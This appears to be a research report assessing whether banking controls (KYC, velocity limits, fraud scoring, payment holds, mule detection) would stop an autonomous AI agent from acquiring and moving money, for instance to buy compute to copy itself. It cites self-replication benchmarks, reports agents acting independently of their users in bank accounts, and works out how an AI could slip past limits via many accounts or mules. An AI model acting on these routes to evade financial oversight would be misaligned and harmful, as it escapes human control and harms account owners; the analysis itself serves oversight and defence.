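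Countries can also use an instant system for just the domestic part of an international payment. Australia has done this for incoming payments since 2023, so a bank there can credit a customer at night or on a Sunday. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve Board proposed letting American banks use intermediaries to send money through FedNow, which would open the system to international payments, according to PYMNTS's *Cross Border Commerce*. More than 30 banks use Swift's own scheme, which completes some payments in under a minute.

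Better links would remove much of the wait for banks and payment systems to open, but they wouldn't remove capital controls or requests for invoices. Swift says the same about stablecoins. Large payments to countries with strict controls would probably remain slow.

### Faster payments and weaker screening

Some observers worry that faster payments will be less safe. The Atlantic Council's *Faster, cheaper, safer?* (2026) argues that pursuing one of the G20's goals for payments may undermine another. Tim Adams, head of the Institute of International Finance, a trade association for financial firms, said that growing fraud means security must "retake a prominent place in the agenda" (FinTech Global, *FSB summit accelerates roadmap for global payments*, 2026). A bank that has to credit a payment within an hour has little time to question it, and the recipient may spend the money before anyone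 spots a problem.

One reply is that screening causes little of today's delay, so banks can speed up payments without screening less. FSB chair Andrew Bailey wants to cut compliance costs without weakening the rules, according to FXC Intelligence (2026). The target also allows a quarter of payments to take up to a business day, which leaves banks time to be cautious.

Better data could make the checks faster and more accurate. In 2025, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, revised its "travel rule" on the information payments must carry. International payments above a threshold of at most $1,000 will have to include standard details about the sender and recipient, which should reduce false alarms. The recipient's bank will have to check for signs of fraud or a misdirected payment. Financial firms have until the end of 2030 to comply,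 three years after the deadline for faster payments.

The reply is convincing for routine payments. It is less convincing for a payment that only looks routine, such as one an AI makes from a real company's account with a real invoice. Screening might pass that payment whether it was fast or slow, but a slow one would at least give the company's staff a chance to notice it before the supplier had the money. Delay can also help thieves, as when mismatched weekends slowed the response to the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank.

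Banks would also catch more suspicious payments if they could share what they know across borders. The FSB's 2026 report found almost no progress that year on sharing data such as fraud information. The number of jurisdictions that told the FSB they require firms to store some data locally rose from 23 to 39, and eight of those said they had no legal way to send it abroad. A bank in one of those eight could have good reason to suspect a customer but be unable to warn the foreign bank about to receive the money.

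## Opening an account, and using someone else's

The payments described so far all start from an existing account. An AI agent without one would have to get through a bank's identity checks (KYC) or use the account of somebody who had already passed them.

### What the bank has to establish

For a personal account, an American bank must collect the customer's legal name, date of birth, home address and an official identification number, then verify the customer's identity. Crawford (2026), in *Founder Identity Verification*, describes this process for customers of Meow, a San Francisco company that offers business accounts through a partner bank. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Plaid, a company that runs such checks, compares the two faces, then checks the applicant's Social Security number against official records and the address against postal databases.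 The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, so investigators can still find the person after the money has gone.

A business account takes more work to open. The bank has to confirm that the company exists, usually from its registration papers and tax number, and then identify the people behind it. For most private companies, American rules require the names of anyone who owns at least 25%, plus one person who runs the business, such as its chief executive. An AI couldn't avoid the rule by setting up a company with no large shareholder, because the bank would still need the name of someone who runs it.

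Banks also have to understand what the account is for, because they will later check whether payments fit that purpose. A bakery that expects $30,000 a month in card sales will probably attract questions if it receives $3 million from abroad. American banks don't have to ask every customer where their money came from, but they usually ask the riskier ones. An AI could produce brokerage statements if it had earned the money by trading, but it would have no genuine records to show if it had stolen it.

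### From minutes to weeks

Many banks open personal accounts online within minutes if the automatic checks succeed. Small business accounts can open almost as quickly. Meow advertises that customers can apply in under ten minutes, and Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) says the whole process takes about a minute. Both figures are closer to a best case than an average, because Archetype is an investor in Meow and the ten minutes don't include the bank's decision.

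Larger companies wait much longer. Financial firms surveyed by Thomson Reuters in 2017 took about a month on average to accept a new corporate client. Software has improved since then, but much of the wait is for people to find, send and read documents.

Crawford's list of failed checks shows which ones slow an application. If a photograph is blurry, the applicant only has to try again. If the selfie repeatedly fails to match the document, or the Social Security number doesn't match official records, an employee has to review the case. A match with a sanctions list blocks the application immediately. If a foreign founder has no American tax number, the bank decides case by case whether a passport is enough.

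Complicated ownership also adds time, because each answer can lead to another question. Suppose a company belongs to a holding company abroad, which belongs to a trust with two beneficiaries. The bank asks for documents about the holding company, then the trust, then the beneficiaries. If the customer takes three business days to send each reply and the bank takes two to read it, the process lasts 15 business days. An AI that replied immediately would cut this to six, and if it sent everything at the start, the bank might need only two. The AI would still have to wait for steps done in person, such as a notary certifying a passport.

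### Changing rules on company ownership

The United States has reduced what companies must tell the government about their owners. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). FinCEN also said it would delete the information that Americans had already reported. Banks must still ask companies who owns them, but can no longer expect a national database to check the answers against.

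Banks also have to identify a company's owners less often. Until February 2026, they had to do so every time the company opened another account. An order from FinCEN now requires it only when a company opens its first account at a bank, when something casts doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. In November, FinCEN proposed writing this change into its rules. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change on the grounds that collecting the same information repeatedly has little value. That is true if the owners haven't changed, but if someone has quietly bought the company since it opened its first account, the bank has one fewer chance to find out.

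The same proposal would make one check stricter by no longer letting a company's owner give an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number. Meow accepted them as of July 2026, so the change could affect some of its foreign customers. The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

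Britain has moved in the opposite direction. Since November 18, 2025, a company's directors have had to verify their identities before it can be formed. People who control the company must do so within 14 days of its formation. After a year, about 90% of live companies had complied, according to *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026). The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the agency's first prosecutions over the requirement in September.

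Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) sets out a broad British definition of control, which covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who influences its key decisions without formally owning anything. An AI whose advice a director always followed would have that kind of influence, but identity verification applies only to people. The director would honestly pass it, and nothing in the register would show that software was making the decisions.

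In the EU, a new anti-money-laundering regulation will apply from July 10, 2027 (Law Society of Ireland's *AMLA seeks views on draft standards*). It binds firms directly, so countries don't have to pass their own versions as they did with earlier EU directives. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, has been drafting the detailed standards for customer checks and planned to send them to the European Commission in the third quarter of 2026. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AMLR is approaching*, firms won't have to update every existing customer's file by July 2027 and should start with the riskiest. An existing account that looks low-risk could therefore remain under the older checks for some time afterwards.

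### How well AI does against identity checks

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could get past an identity check. The test was part of *RepliBench*, which divided the ability to spread across the internet without human help into smaller skills, including getting money and renting computers. The models had to fabricate an identity card and a matching selfie that would pass a simple simulated check. They failed completely, and many of their cards were crude drawings. The Institute concluded that such models would face serious barriers to using ordinary finance unless people helped them.

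The models did much better on other tasks. The paper *RepliBench* reports that the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts for 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

The identity result is now a poor guide to what AI can do. Better image generators appeared soon after the tests, and the Institute expected scores on this task to improve substantially. At the end of 2025, it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. That figure covers many skills besides passing identity checks, but today's models are stronger still. It would be unwise to assume that they can't produce convincing images of identity cards.

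A convincing picture is also only part of a real check. A bank that looks up a Social Security number may find that it belongs to nobody, or to someone with a different date of birth, however good the photograph is. Banks also limit retries, which matters when reading benchmark scores. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

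1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts has only about a 6.7% chance of succeeding on each one. If a bank allowed three attempts, it would succeed about 19% of the time, and the failures might bring its application to an employee's attention.

False identities were a large problem before AI could produce good fakes. FinCEN found that about 1.6 million, or 42%, of the suspicious activity reports that financial firms filed in 2021 were related to identity. Those reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. They include impersonation and stolen logins as well as invented people, and the dollar figure includes payments that firms stopped, so it doesn't measure losses. It also excludes false customers nobody noticed.

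The evidence on deepfakes is thinner. FinCEN warned in November 2024 that reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023, but it gave no total, and general fraud figures don't supply one. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* cites $12.5 billion in losses that American consumers reported for 2024, but $5.7 billion of this came from investment scams, and a scammer can run one without fooling a bank's identity check.

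The Dallas Fed expects AI to let people with little expertise commit fraud and to scale fraud up within hours. It also describes a defence that improves with scale, in which banks pool signs of deepfakes and update their detection software. They can do this because American law protects them from civil liability when they share certain information about suspicious customers. If an AI tried the same false face at several banks, the first refusal might make later ones more likely.

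### Accounts that agents open for people

In November 2024, the blogger dgwbirch (2024) wrote that an AI could not open a bank account, although nothing stopped it from using one. By April 2026, Meow was advertising accounts that agents could open. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that an agent could form a company, get its tax number, open an account, issue cards and send payments, all from a single typed instruction.

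After the agent fills in the forms, the company's founder still has to complete Plaid's identity check on a phone or computer, using a link the agent provides. Crawford calls this the only step that needs a human. The agent learns whether and when the founder passed, but never sees the selfie, identity document or Social Security number. This protects the founder from an agent that might misuse or leak them, though an agent with access to the founder's email or files may find copies there.

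The agent does not become the bank's customer. Archetype, though enthusiastic about the product, says American banking law requires the legal account holder to be the person or company that passed the checks. An AI is neither a person nor a company, so it can't own the deposit or sue the bank to get it back. The bank can close the account over what the agent does, and a court can order the customer to hand over the money.

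However, an account's legal owner may not be the one making the decisions. A founder might verify an account and then not look at it for months. Meow also lets a founder reuse the same verification for later companies, so an agent might open accounts for several businesses after its user has taken one selfie. Investigators could still trace all the accounts to that person, which would help them find out afterwards what happened but might not slow the agent down.

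Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, has launched a business account that an AI agent can "hold", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The account includes an identity check on the agent, and Ant monitors what the agent does in real time. But the product is for businesses, which set the agent's permissions and can step in, so it doesn't give an account to an AI with nobody behind it. Such an AI would find it easier to get a crypto wallet.

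### Using an account that already exists

An agent that uses its user's or employer's account does not need a new identity, because the owner has already passed the checks. It also inherits the account's history. Criminals gain a similar advantage by recruiting account holders, known as money mules, but an agent's user may have given it access for ordinary reasons.

Many people already do this without telling their bank. In October 2026, large American banks said they had found outside AI agents in customers' online accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, which broke the bank's terms of service. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who described agents acting independently of their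 users' instructions. JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi have restricted outside agents in response, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026).

These cases give some support to Denton's hope that banks could control agents' access to money, since the banks noticed at least some undeclared agents. The cases can't show how many others went unnoticed. Speakers at an American Banker conference warned that banks had built their defences to stop human impostors, not software using a customer's own login. An agent might also pay only the usual bills for months before making a payment its user didn't want.

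An agent inside a company could reach much more money. Large companies commonly require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it, so an agent would need both logins to make a payment without a colleague's approval. The bank might then see two authorised users following the normal procedure, even though one piece of software had made both decisions.

### Payment products for agents

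Banks and payment companies would rather give agents a separate, limited way to pay than have them use their owners' passwords. The table lists some of the main products.

| Product | What the agent can use | Limits and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Meow | A business account and cards | A person approves each transfer by default; the customer can set caps per payment and per day |
| Robinhood's agent accounts | Money kept apart from the customer's other funds | Spending limits and a kill switch |
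| Ant International's account for agents | A business account | Permissions set by the business, which can step in |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | A substitute card number | Spending limits and conditions set by the cardholder |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A substitute card number | Agents must register, and the cardholder controls what they may buy |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Signed permission to use the buyer's chosen payment method | The buyer approves a basket of goods, or sets conditions in advance |
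| OpenAI's Dots | Whatever accounts the user connects | The connected accounts' own limits still apply |

When an agent pays with a substitute card number, the card company can tell that an agent is paying and can cancel the agent's access without cancelling the customer's card. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa has been building a similar system, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026). Mastercard's register of agents is close to the compulsory one that Denton proposes, except that a company runs it and agents can avoid it by using an ordinary card number.

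Google developed its protocol with PayPal and other companies. If the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the buyer signs off on the exact goods and price. If the buyer is away, the agent works from an instruction signed earlier, such as permission to buy two concert tickets for no more than $200 when they go on sale. The agent can then act within seconds, even at 3 a.m., but can make only the purchase described. A vague instruction with a high price limit would give it much more freedom.

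In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases. A Dot connected to a card with a $5,000 limit could not borrow more than that on the card, but it might spend the whole amount before its owner looked at the statement.

Companies differ on who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Robinhood leaves the risk with the customer. Ant says it will cover all losses if a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction. These policies give Ant more reason to look for unusual payments and stop them early, and Robinhood's customers more reason to set low limits.

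How much these controls slow an agent depends largely on the customer's settings. Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, says that by default Meow's agents can't move money until a person approves the payment, by text message for example. An agent that finds a supplier at midnight may have to wait until its user wakes up. But according to Archetype, customers can give an agent full autonomy, and a busy company has good reason to do so. If its agent requested 300 payments a day and a manager spent 20 seconds on each, approving them would take 100 minutes. The manager might raise the threshold for approval, or start approving payments without reading the requests.

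## Limits, holds and compliance reviews on outgoing payments

When an agent can use an account and has any approval its owner requires, the bank still checks each payment. Most of these checks are automatic and finish before a customer would notice them. A few can hold up a payment for days, and several countries have recently given banks more power to delay payments.

### The checks in order

Banks differ in the order they use, but a large payment would typically meet these checks:

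| Check | Usual time | If the payment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the amount | Milliseconds | The bank refuses it |
| Velocity limit | Milliseconds | The bank refuses or holds it |
| Fraud score | Milliseconds | The bank asks for confirmation, holds it or refuses it |
| Payee's name | Seconds | The payer gets a warning |
| Sanctions screening | Seconds, or days for a possible match | The bank freezes or rejects it |
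| Human review | Minutes to days | The bank refuses it |
| Report to the authorities | Days or weeks | Usually nothing happens to the payment itself |

A velocity limit caps how much, or how often, an account may pay within a set time. This reduces the advantage of software that can send payments quickly. If an account can make 20 payments an hour, 1,000 payments take 50 hours, whether a person or software sends them.

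In 2025, FedNow began letting banks set thresholds for the value and frequency of payments by type of customer, from established businesses to new individual account holders, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*. A company that an AI agent formed last week would probably get a lower threshold than a ten-year-old firm with the same balance. Fear of fraud also helps explain why many banks still receive instant payments but don't send them. In a survey reported by Payments Dive, payment processors and bank technology companies expected about 75% of American financial institutions to be able to receive instant payments by 2028, but only about 35% to be able to send them.

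Fraud-scoring software estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. It may consider the amount, the hour, the customer's device and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. The bank steps in when the score exceeds a threshold it has chosen. A lower threshold catches more frauds but also stops more honest payments.

Banks in the UK and the EU also compare the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. The check helps a customer who has the wrong account number or is dealing with an impostor. It would barely slow an AI paying a supplier it had chosen, because the names would match.

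Sanctions screening compares the names in a payment with government lists of people, companies and countries that banks may not deal with. The software also looks for near matches, because many names have several English spellings. An honest customer with a common name can therefore set off an alert. An employee may clear it in minutes if a date of birth is enough to rule out a match, or in days if the bank needs documents. If the match is real, the money can stay frozen for years. These lists don't name AI systems, so screening would catch an AI only if it paid or acted through someone on a list. A government could add a company that was acting for an AI, but it would first have to find out about the company.

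An employee who reviews a payment may phone the customer, ask for an invoice or contact the recipient's bank.

Firms often report a suspicious payment to the authorities after the money has gone. American banks generally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after they notice something wrong, and they don't need permission to let the payment proceed. British firms filed 866,616 such reports in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most of these reports gave investigators information without stopping any money.

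### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones. That produces 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 7.4% of the alerts are for fraudulent payments.

In general, if a share p of payments are frauds, and the software flags a share d of the frauds and a share f of the honest payments, the share of alerts that are frauds is

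pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is 0.001, d is 0.8 and f is 0.01. The result is low because honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so a 1% error rate among them produces more alerts than there are frauds.

If each alert takes an employee 10 minutes, reviewing all 10,790 takes about 1,800 hours. A bank that handled a million payments a day would need about 225 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would clear about 12 legitimate payments for every fraud they found. The bank can hire more reviewers, spend less time on each alert, or raise the alert threshold and miss more frauds. Most banks can't afford to have a person look closely at every unusual payment, and customers would object to the delays.

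The problem would be worse when trying to catch an AI misusing an account, because such payments would probably be much rarer than ordinary fraud. If one payment in a million were of this kind, and the software flagged it, it would be among about 10,000 false alarms. The reviewers would also be looking for signs of a scam, which the payment might not show.

### Powers to delay a payment in the UK

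British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, they can take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer caused the payment through fraud or dishonesty. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions. If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the bank must have its grounds by the end of Friday and can then hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday. It may use the time only to contact the customer or others who could help, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and it must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied.

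This power fits cases where a scammer has tricked a customer or the customer's AI agent. It fits less well if the agent is pursuing its own aims, because the law refers to dishonesty by a "person" and an AI isn't one. The bank might still be able to refuse the payment under its contract with the customer.

A bank that suspects its own customer can't use the four-day hold, but money laundering law may let it delay the payment for longer. If the bank thinks the money comes from crime, it risks committing an offence by moving it, so it can ask the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering". The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it doesn't reply in that time, the bank can treat the request as granted. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days while investigators decide whether to seek a court order freezing the money. This moratorium can be extended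 by 31 days at a time, up to 186 days in total (Clifford Chance, 2025).

Few payments wait that long. The agency received 57,666 of these requests in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Fewer than 7% of suspicious activity reports asked for permission to go ahead. Decisions took 2.8 days on average, down from 3.1 the year before, and refusals kept a record £382.6 million from suspects. The Paypers counted 151 court-approved extensions of the moratorium, about one for every 380 requests.

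Under these rules, an AI could lose access to stolen money for months. But if it had earned the money lawfully, by freelance work or trading, the bank would have no criminal property to report, no matter how dangerous the AI's intended purchase was. Terrorist financing laws do cover what money is for, but no similar law covers an AI buying computers to copy itself. Denton's proposed powers to deny service to agents would have to fill this gap.

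### Cooling-off periods in Singapore and India

Since October 15, 2025, Singapore's seven major retail banks have applied a rule to accounts with at least S$50,000 (a little under US$40,000) that doesn't depend on an employee becoming suspicious. If a digital payment would bring the total sent within 24 hours to more than half the account's balance, the bank holds that payment and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025*, 2025). For example, if a customer with S$200,000 sends S$90,000 in the morning and S$20,000 in the afternoon, the first payment goes through and the second triggers the rule.

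The customer can use the 24 hours to cancel, but if nobody does anything, the bank releases the money automatically. This works well for a scam victim who has second thoughts, but it might work badly for someone whose AI agent is making the payments. The bank sends its warning through the same app or website the agent uses, so the owner might never see it. If a bank rejects the payment instead, someone has to verify it before it can go ahead, so the owner has a better chance of finding out.

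The Association of Banks in Singapore chose the S$50,000 threshold partly to limit false alarms. Its *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) say a lower threshold could inconvenience most customers. Customers can't approve a recipient in advance, and even a transfer to their own account at another bank may trigger a hold, because the first bank can't see who owns the second account. Fintech News Singapore reported that people had written to a newspaper to complain about such delays, and that the banks and their regulator said they were refining the rule.

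India considered a much broader delay but left it out of its draft rules. In April 2026, the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed holding most transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more for an hour, during which the payer could cancel. RBI's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) argued that the threshold would spare small payments but cover about 98.5% of the money lost in reported frauds. Payments to merchants would have been exempt, and customers could have exempted recipients they trusted. The RBI acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to use that exemption.

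The draft rules that followed on November 23 omit the one-hour delay and a proposed ceiling on how much an account could receive in a year without extra checks, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). They would instead let customers set their own limits for each payment, recipient and day, and use a "stop switch" to block new outgoing payments immediately. The switch would be useful for cutting off a misbehaving agent if its owner noticed in time. Recurring payments that a customer had already set up would continue, according to MK's *RBI draft*, so an agent's existing server subscription might keep running. The RBI is taking comments until December 14, 2026, and plans to bring most of the rules into force in July 2027.

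From July 2027, payment banks in India, which take small deposits but don't lend, may block withdrawals from a highly suspicious account if a senior employee approves, according to webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026). The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued the final rules on November 27. The customer has seven days to explain, and the bank then has another seven to decide. If the bank is still suspicious, it tells the police, and it must normally lift the block on the 31st day after that unless the authorities want it to continue. A customer who takes the full seven days to explain could therefore be unable to withdraw money for more than six weeks. The RBI warned banks against applying these blocks mechanically to whole accounts, which would cause serious problems for honest customers flagged by mistake.

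### Better fraud against better detection

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI is making some fraud harder to spot and also helping banks detect it, but it doesn't show which effect is larger.

After earlier warnings about AI fakes from British investigators, a taskforce of banks and law enforcement agencies circulated an alert in April 2026 that used its members' data to confirm that criminals were already using AI to get past customer checks. The alert estimates the scale of the problem but isn't public. UKFIU's *SARs in Action* (2026) describes accounts that criminals opened with AI-altered images or video, then used for fraud and to launder drug trafficking money. In Axios' *AI's threat to your money*, Laura Spiekerman, a co-founder of the fraud-prevention company Alloy, said AI was making fraud "so convincing and so cheap" that people need to rethink how they store money. Her company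 sells protection against fraud, so this is weaker evidence than the taskforce's alert.

National fraud figures are less alarming. In Singapore, scams fell 26% and losses fell 12.6% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. In India, reported digital payment frauds rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 2.8 million in 2025, but the money involved barely grew, from ₹228 billion to ₹229 billion (about $2.5 billion), so the average fraud shrank from about ₹95,000 to ₹82,000. These totals also depend on police work, public warnings and how many victims come forward, so they can't be used to measure how much AI helped fraudsters or banks. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that AI had overwhelmed the banks by the end of 2025.

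The RBI also says that criminals now rarely take over accounts in India, and that in most frauds they deceive victims into sending the money themselves. If that is right, an AI might find it easier to persuade an account's owner to make a payment than to break into the account.

In 2024, an RBI subsidiary built an AI system to help banks find accounts that pass on stolen money. The RBI is also working on a platform that would score the recipient's risk before each payment leaves. The table below gives an idea of how much such tools could help. Each row changes one assumption in the earlier example of a million payments.

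| Change | Alerts | Share that are frauds | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,790 | 7.4% | 200 |
| Software catches 95% of frauds | 10,940 | 8.7% | 50 |
| Software wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest payments | 1,799 | 44.5% | 200 |
| More convincing frauds, so software catches 60% | 10,590 | 5.7% | 400 |
| Cheaper fraud, so there are 10,000 frauds | 17,900 | 44.7% | 2,000 |

Catching more frauds barely reduces the reviewers' work, because most of their alerts are still false. Cutting false alarms by 90% would free most of their time to examine the remaining alerts more closely. Banks could also shorten the queue by using AI for the first review of each alert, but when the customer was also an AI agent, one AI would be judging documents that another had prepared.

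### Customers who routinely pay large sums

Controls that detect unusual behaviour depend on what is usual for the customer. Suppose a person's payments average $500 with a standard deviation of $300, and a company's average $2 million with a standard deviation of $1.5 million. If the bank flags any payment more than three standard deviations above the customer's average, it will flag a $1,500 payment from the person but not a $5 million payment from the company.

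The laws on delaying payments also apply less to companies. Singapore's rule covers only personal accounts. India's one-hour delay would have covered individuals, sole traders and partnerships. In the UK, a larger company can agree with its bank that the four-day hold won't apply to its payments. These exemptions are reasonable in laws meant to prevent scams, because companies lose money when a supplier's payment arrives late. But an AI agent inside a large company's finance department would face fewer forced delays than one using a pensioner's savings account, and the company's own two-person approvals may be a bigger obstacle to it than the bank's checks.

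Banks can flag even large, established businesses. AMLP Forum summarises a British case in which a bank flagged a business account that handled £10 million a year. A £50,000 transfer had links to fraud, and the account had also made crypto payments. The transfer was 0.5% of the account's yearly total, so its size alone would hardly have stood out. The bank asked the authorities for permission to end the relationship, but they refused, and investigators later uncovered a larger fraud network.

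## Many accounts and money mules

An AI agent whose bank lets it send only $10,000 a day could try to use many accounts at once. To move F dollars a day through accounts that can each send L dollars a day, it needs

N = F / L

accounts. If an account lasts T days on average before a bank closes it, the agent has to replace

R = N / T

accounts every day. At $10,000 a day each, moving $10 million a day takes 1,000 accounts. If they last five days, the agent needs 200 new ones daily. The table shows how other limits and lifetimes change the result.

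| Daily limit per account | Days an account lasts | Accounts in use | Replacements per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,500 | 5 | 2,857 | 571 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 200 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 33 |
| $500,000 | 30 | 20 | Fewer than 1 |

Twenty business accounts could move as much money as 1,000 personal ones, but the company behind each would have to convince its bank that it needed to send half a million dollars a day.

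Extra accounts help only if the money starts out spread among them. An AI with $10 million in a single account can't pass it to 999 others faster than that account's limit allows. Parallel accounts are more useful for collecting money from thousands of separate payers. The AI would also need more accounts if the money had to change hands several times. If every dollar passed through three accounts in turn, the AI would need 3,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

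An AI running a lawful business would have little reason to use many accounts to get around transfer limits, because a company can ask its bank for a higher limit. Most of the evidence therefore concerns criminals, who use money mules to receive and pass on illicit money.

### How large known networks are

In July 2026, Spanish police broke up a group that had defrauded victims of €140 million. The group used at least 800 bank accounts and 120 business accounts, and investigators traced €94 million ($107 million) through the network, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). Euronews' *Desarticulada en España una red que estafó 140 millones online* (2026) reports 67 foreign frontmen, so each may have had about a dozen accounts. If the 800 accounts carried all the traced money, they averaged about $134,000 each over their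 lifetimes. That is more than the $50,000 an account carries before it closes in the example above, so 1,000 accounts is a realistic size for a large criminal network. Moving $10 million a day is much less typical, since at that rate the Spanish group would have moved its entire traced total in about 11 days.

Much smaller frauds also need many people. A group in Romania recruited hundreds of mules for a fake-email fraud that made an estimated profit of at least €3 million, according to Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors.

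The largest known networks work partly in cryptocurrency. In a 2026 report chapter that Asia Times republished, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that Chinese-language laundering networks took in $16.1 billion in 2025, or about $44 million a day, through more than 1,799 active wallets. An AI moving $10 million a day would handle almost a quarter as much as all these networks combined. Chainalysis also found that mule services together took 1,277 days to handle their first $1 billion, an average of about $780,000 a day, although they were probably handling more than that by the end.

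These totals are very uncertain. AML Intelligence (2026) reported that Chainalysis declined to detail its methodology. A rival firm, TRM, gave an estimate of over $100 billion for the same kind of networks, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*. The firms may be counting different things, but their estimates differ sixfold, so neither is a reliable measure of how much money such networks can move.

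National figures give a better idea of how hard it would be to find 200 new accounts a day. Members of Cifas, a British fraud prevention service with a database shared by banks and other companies, recorded more than 13,000 cases linked to money mules in the first half of 2026, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). That is about 72 cases a day across the country, and the AI in the example would need almost three times as many new accounts. The British total was 69% higher than a year earlier, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of the rise to better detection and a new category for reporting mules.

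Europol, the EU's police agency, has supported yearly operations against mules in more than 20 countries. The figures below come from the European Banking Federation (2021), its *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Mules per recruiter | Arrests |
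|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 57 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 39 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 23 | 1,013 |

In the 2021 operation, police in all those countries found an average of about 238 mules a day over 77 days. An AI that needed 200 new mules a day would use them up almost as fast.

The supply of mules may be much larger than these counts, because police and banks miss many of them. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) reports that India's registry of suspects has circulated more than two million accounts that were the first to receive stolen money. At 200 a day, two million accounts would last 27 years. But fraudsters across India used them, and banks now know about them.

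Mules also cost money, because some take a cut and some spend what passes through their accounts. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that nearly a fifth of the money leaving mule accounts at Lloyds Bank was spent on debit cards, much of it apparently on ordinary things such as food and taxis. In the crypto networks, Chainalysis found sellers of openly illicit funds accepting 10% to 20% less than the normal price. An AI that lost 10% of $10 million a day would pay $1 million a day to get round its account limits.

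### How banks find linked accounts

A mule's payments often look ordinary one at a time. If a student receives £900 and sends £880 on ten minutes later, the money might be a group's rent. An innocent explanation is less likely if 20 customers do the same thing on one afternoon, all pay the same new company, and several of them log in from the same phone. Banks therefore look for accounts that share devices, addresses or payees, and for money that leaves soon after it arrives.

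Mule accounts tend to empty quickly. Westmore and Owen studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds over eight weeks in 2024. Nearly 28% of the money these accounts received had left within 15 minutes, and another 25% within an hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. This pattern helps the bank recognise a mule, but by the time it is clear, the bank may be able to stop only the next payment. Lloyds' parent company paid for the research, and the data cover only one bank.

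A larger network gives investigators more chances to find it. If each account independently has a 1% chance each day of leading them to the rest, they have about a 10% chance of finding a network of 10 accounts that day and are almost certain to find one of 1,000. If the chance per account is only 0.01%, they still have about a 10% chance of finding the larger network each day, so it is unlikely to last a month. In practice, finding one account may expose only a few others. But the Spanish investigation began with signs of money laundering at 19 companies and uncovered at least 800 accounts. By then, most of the money had gone, and police recovered only about €3 million.

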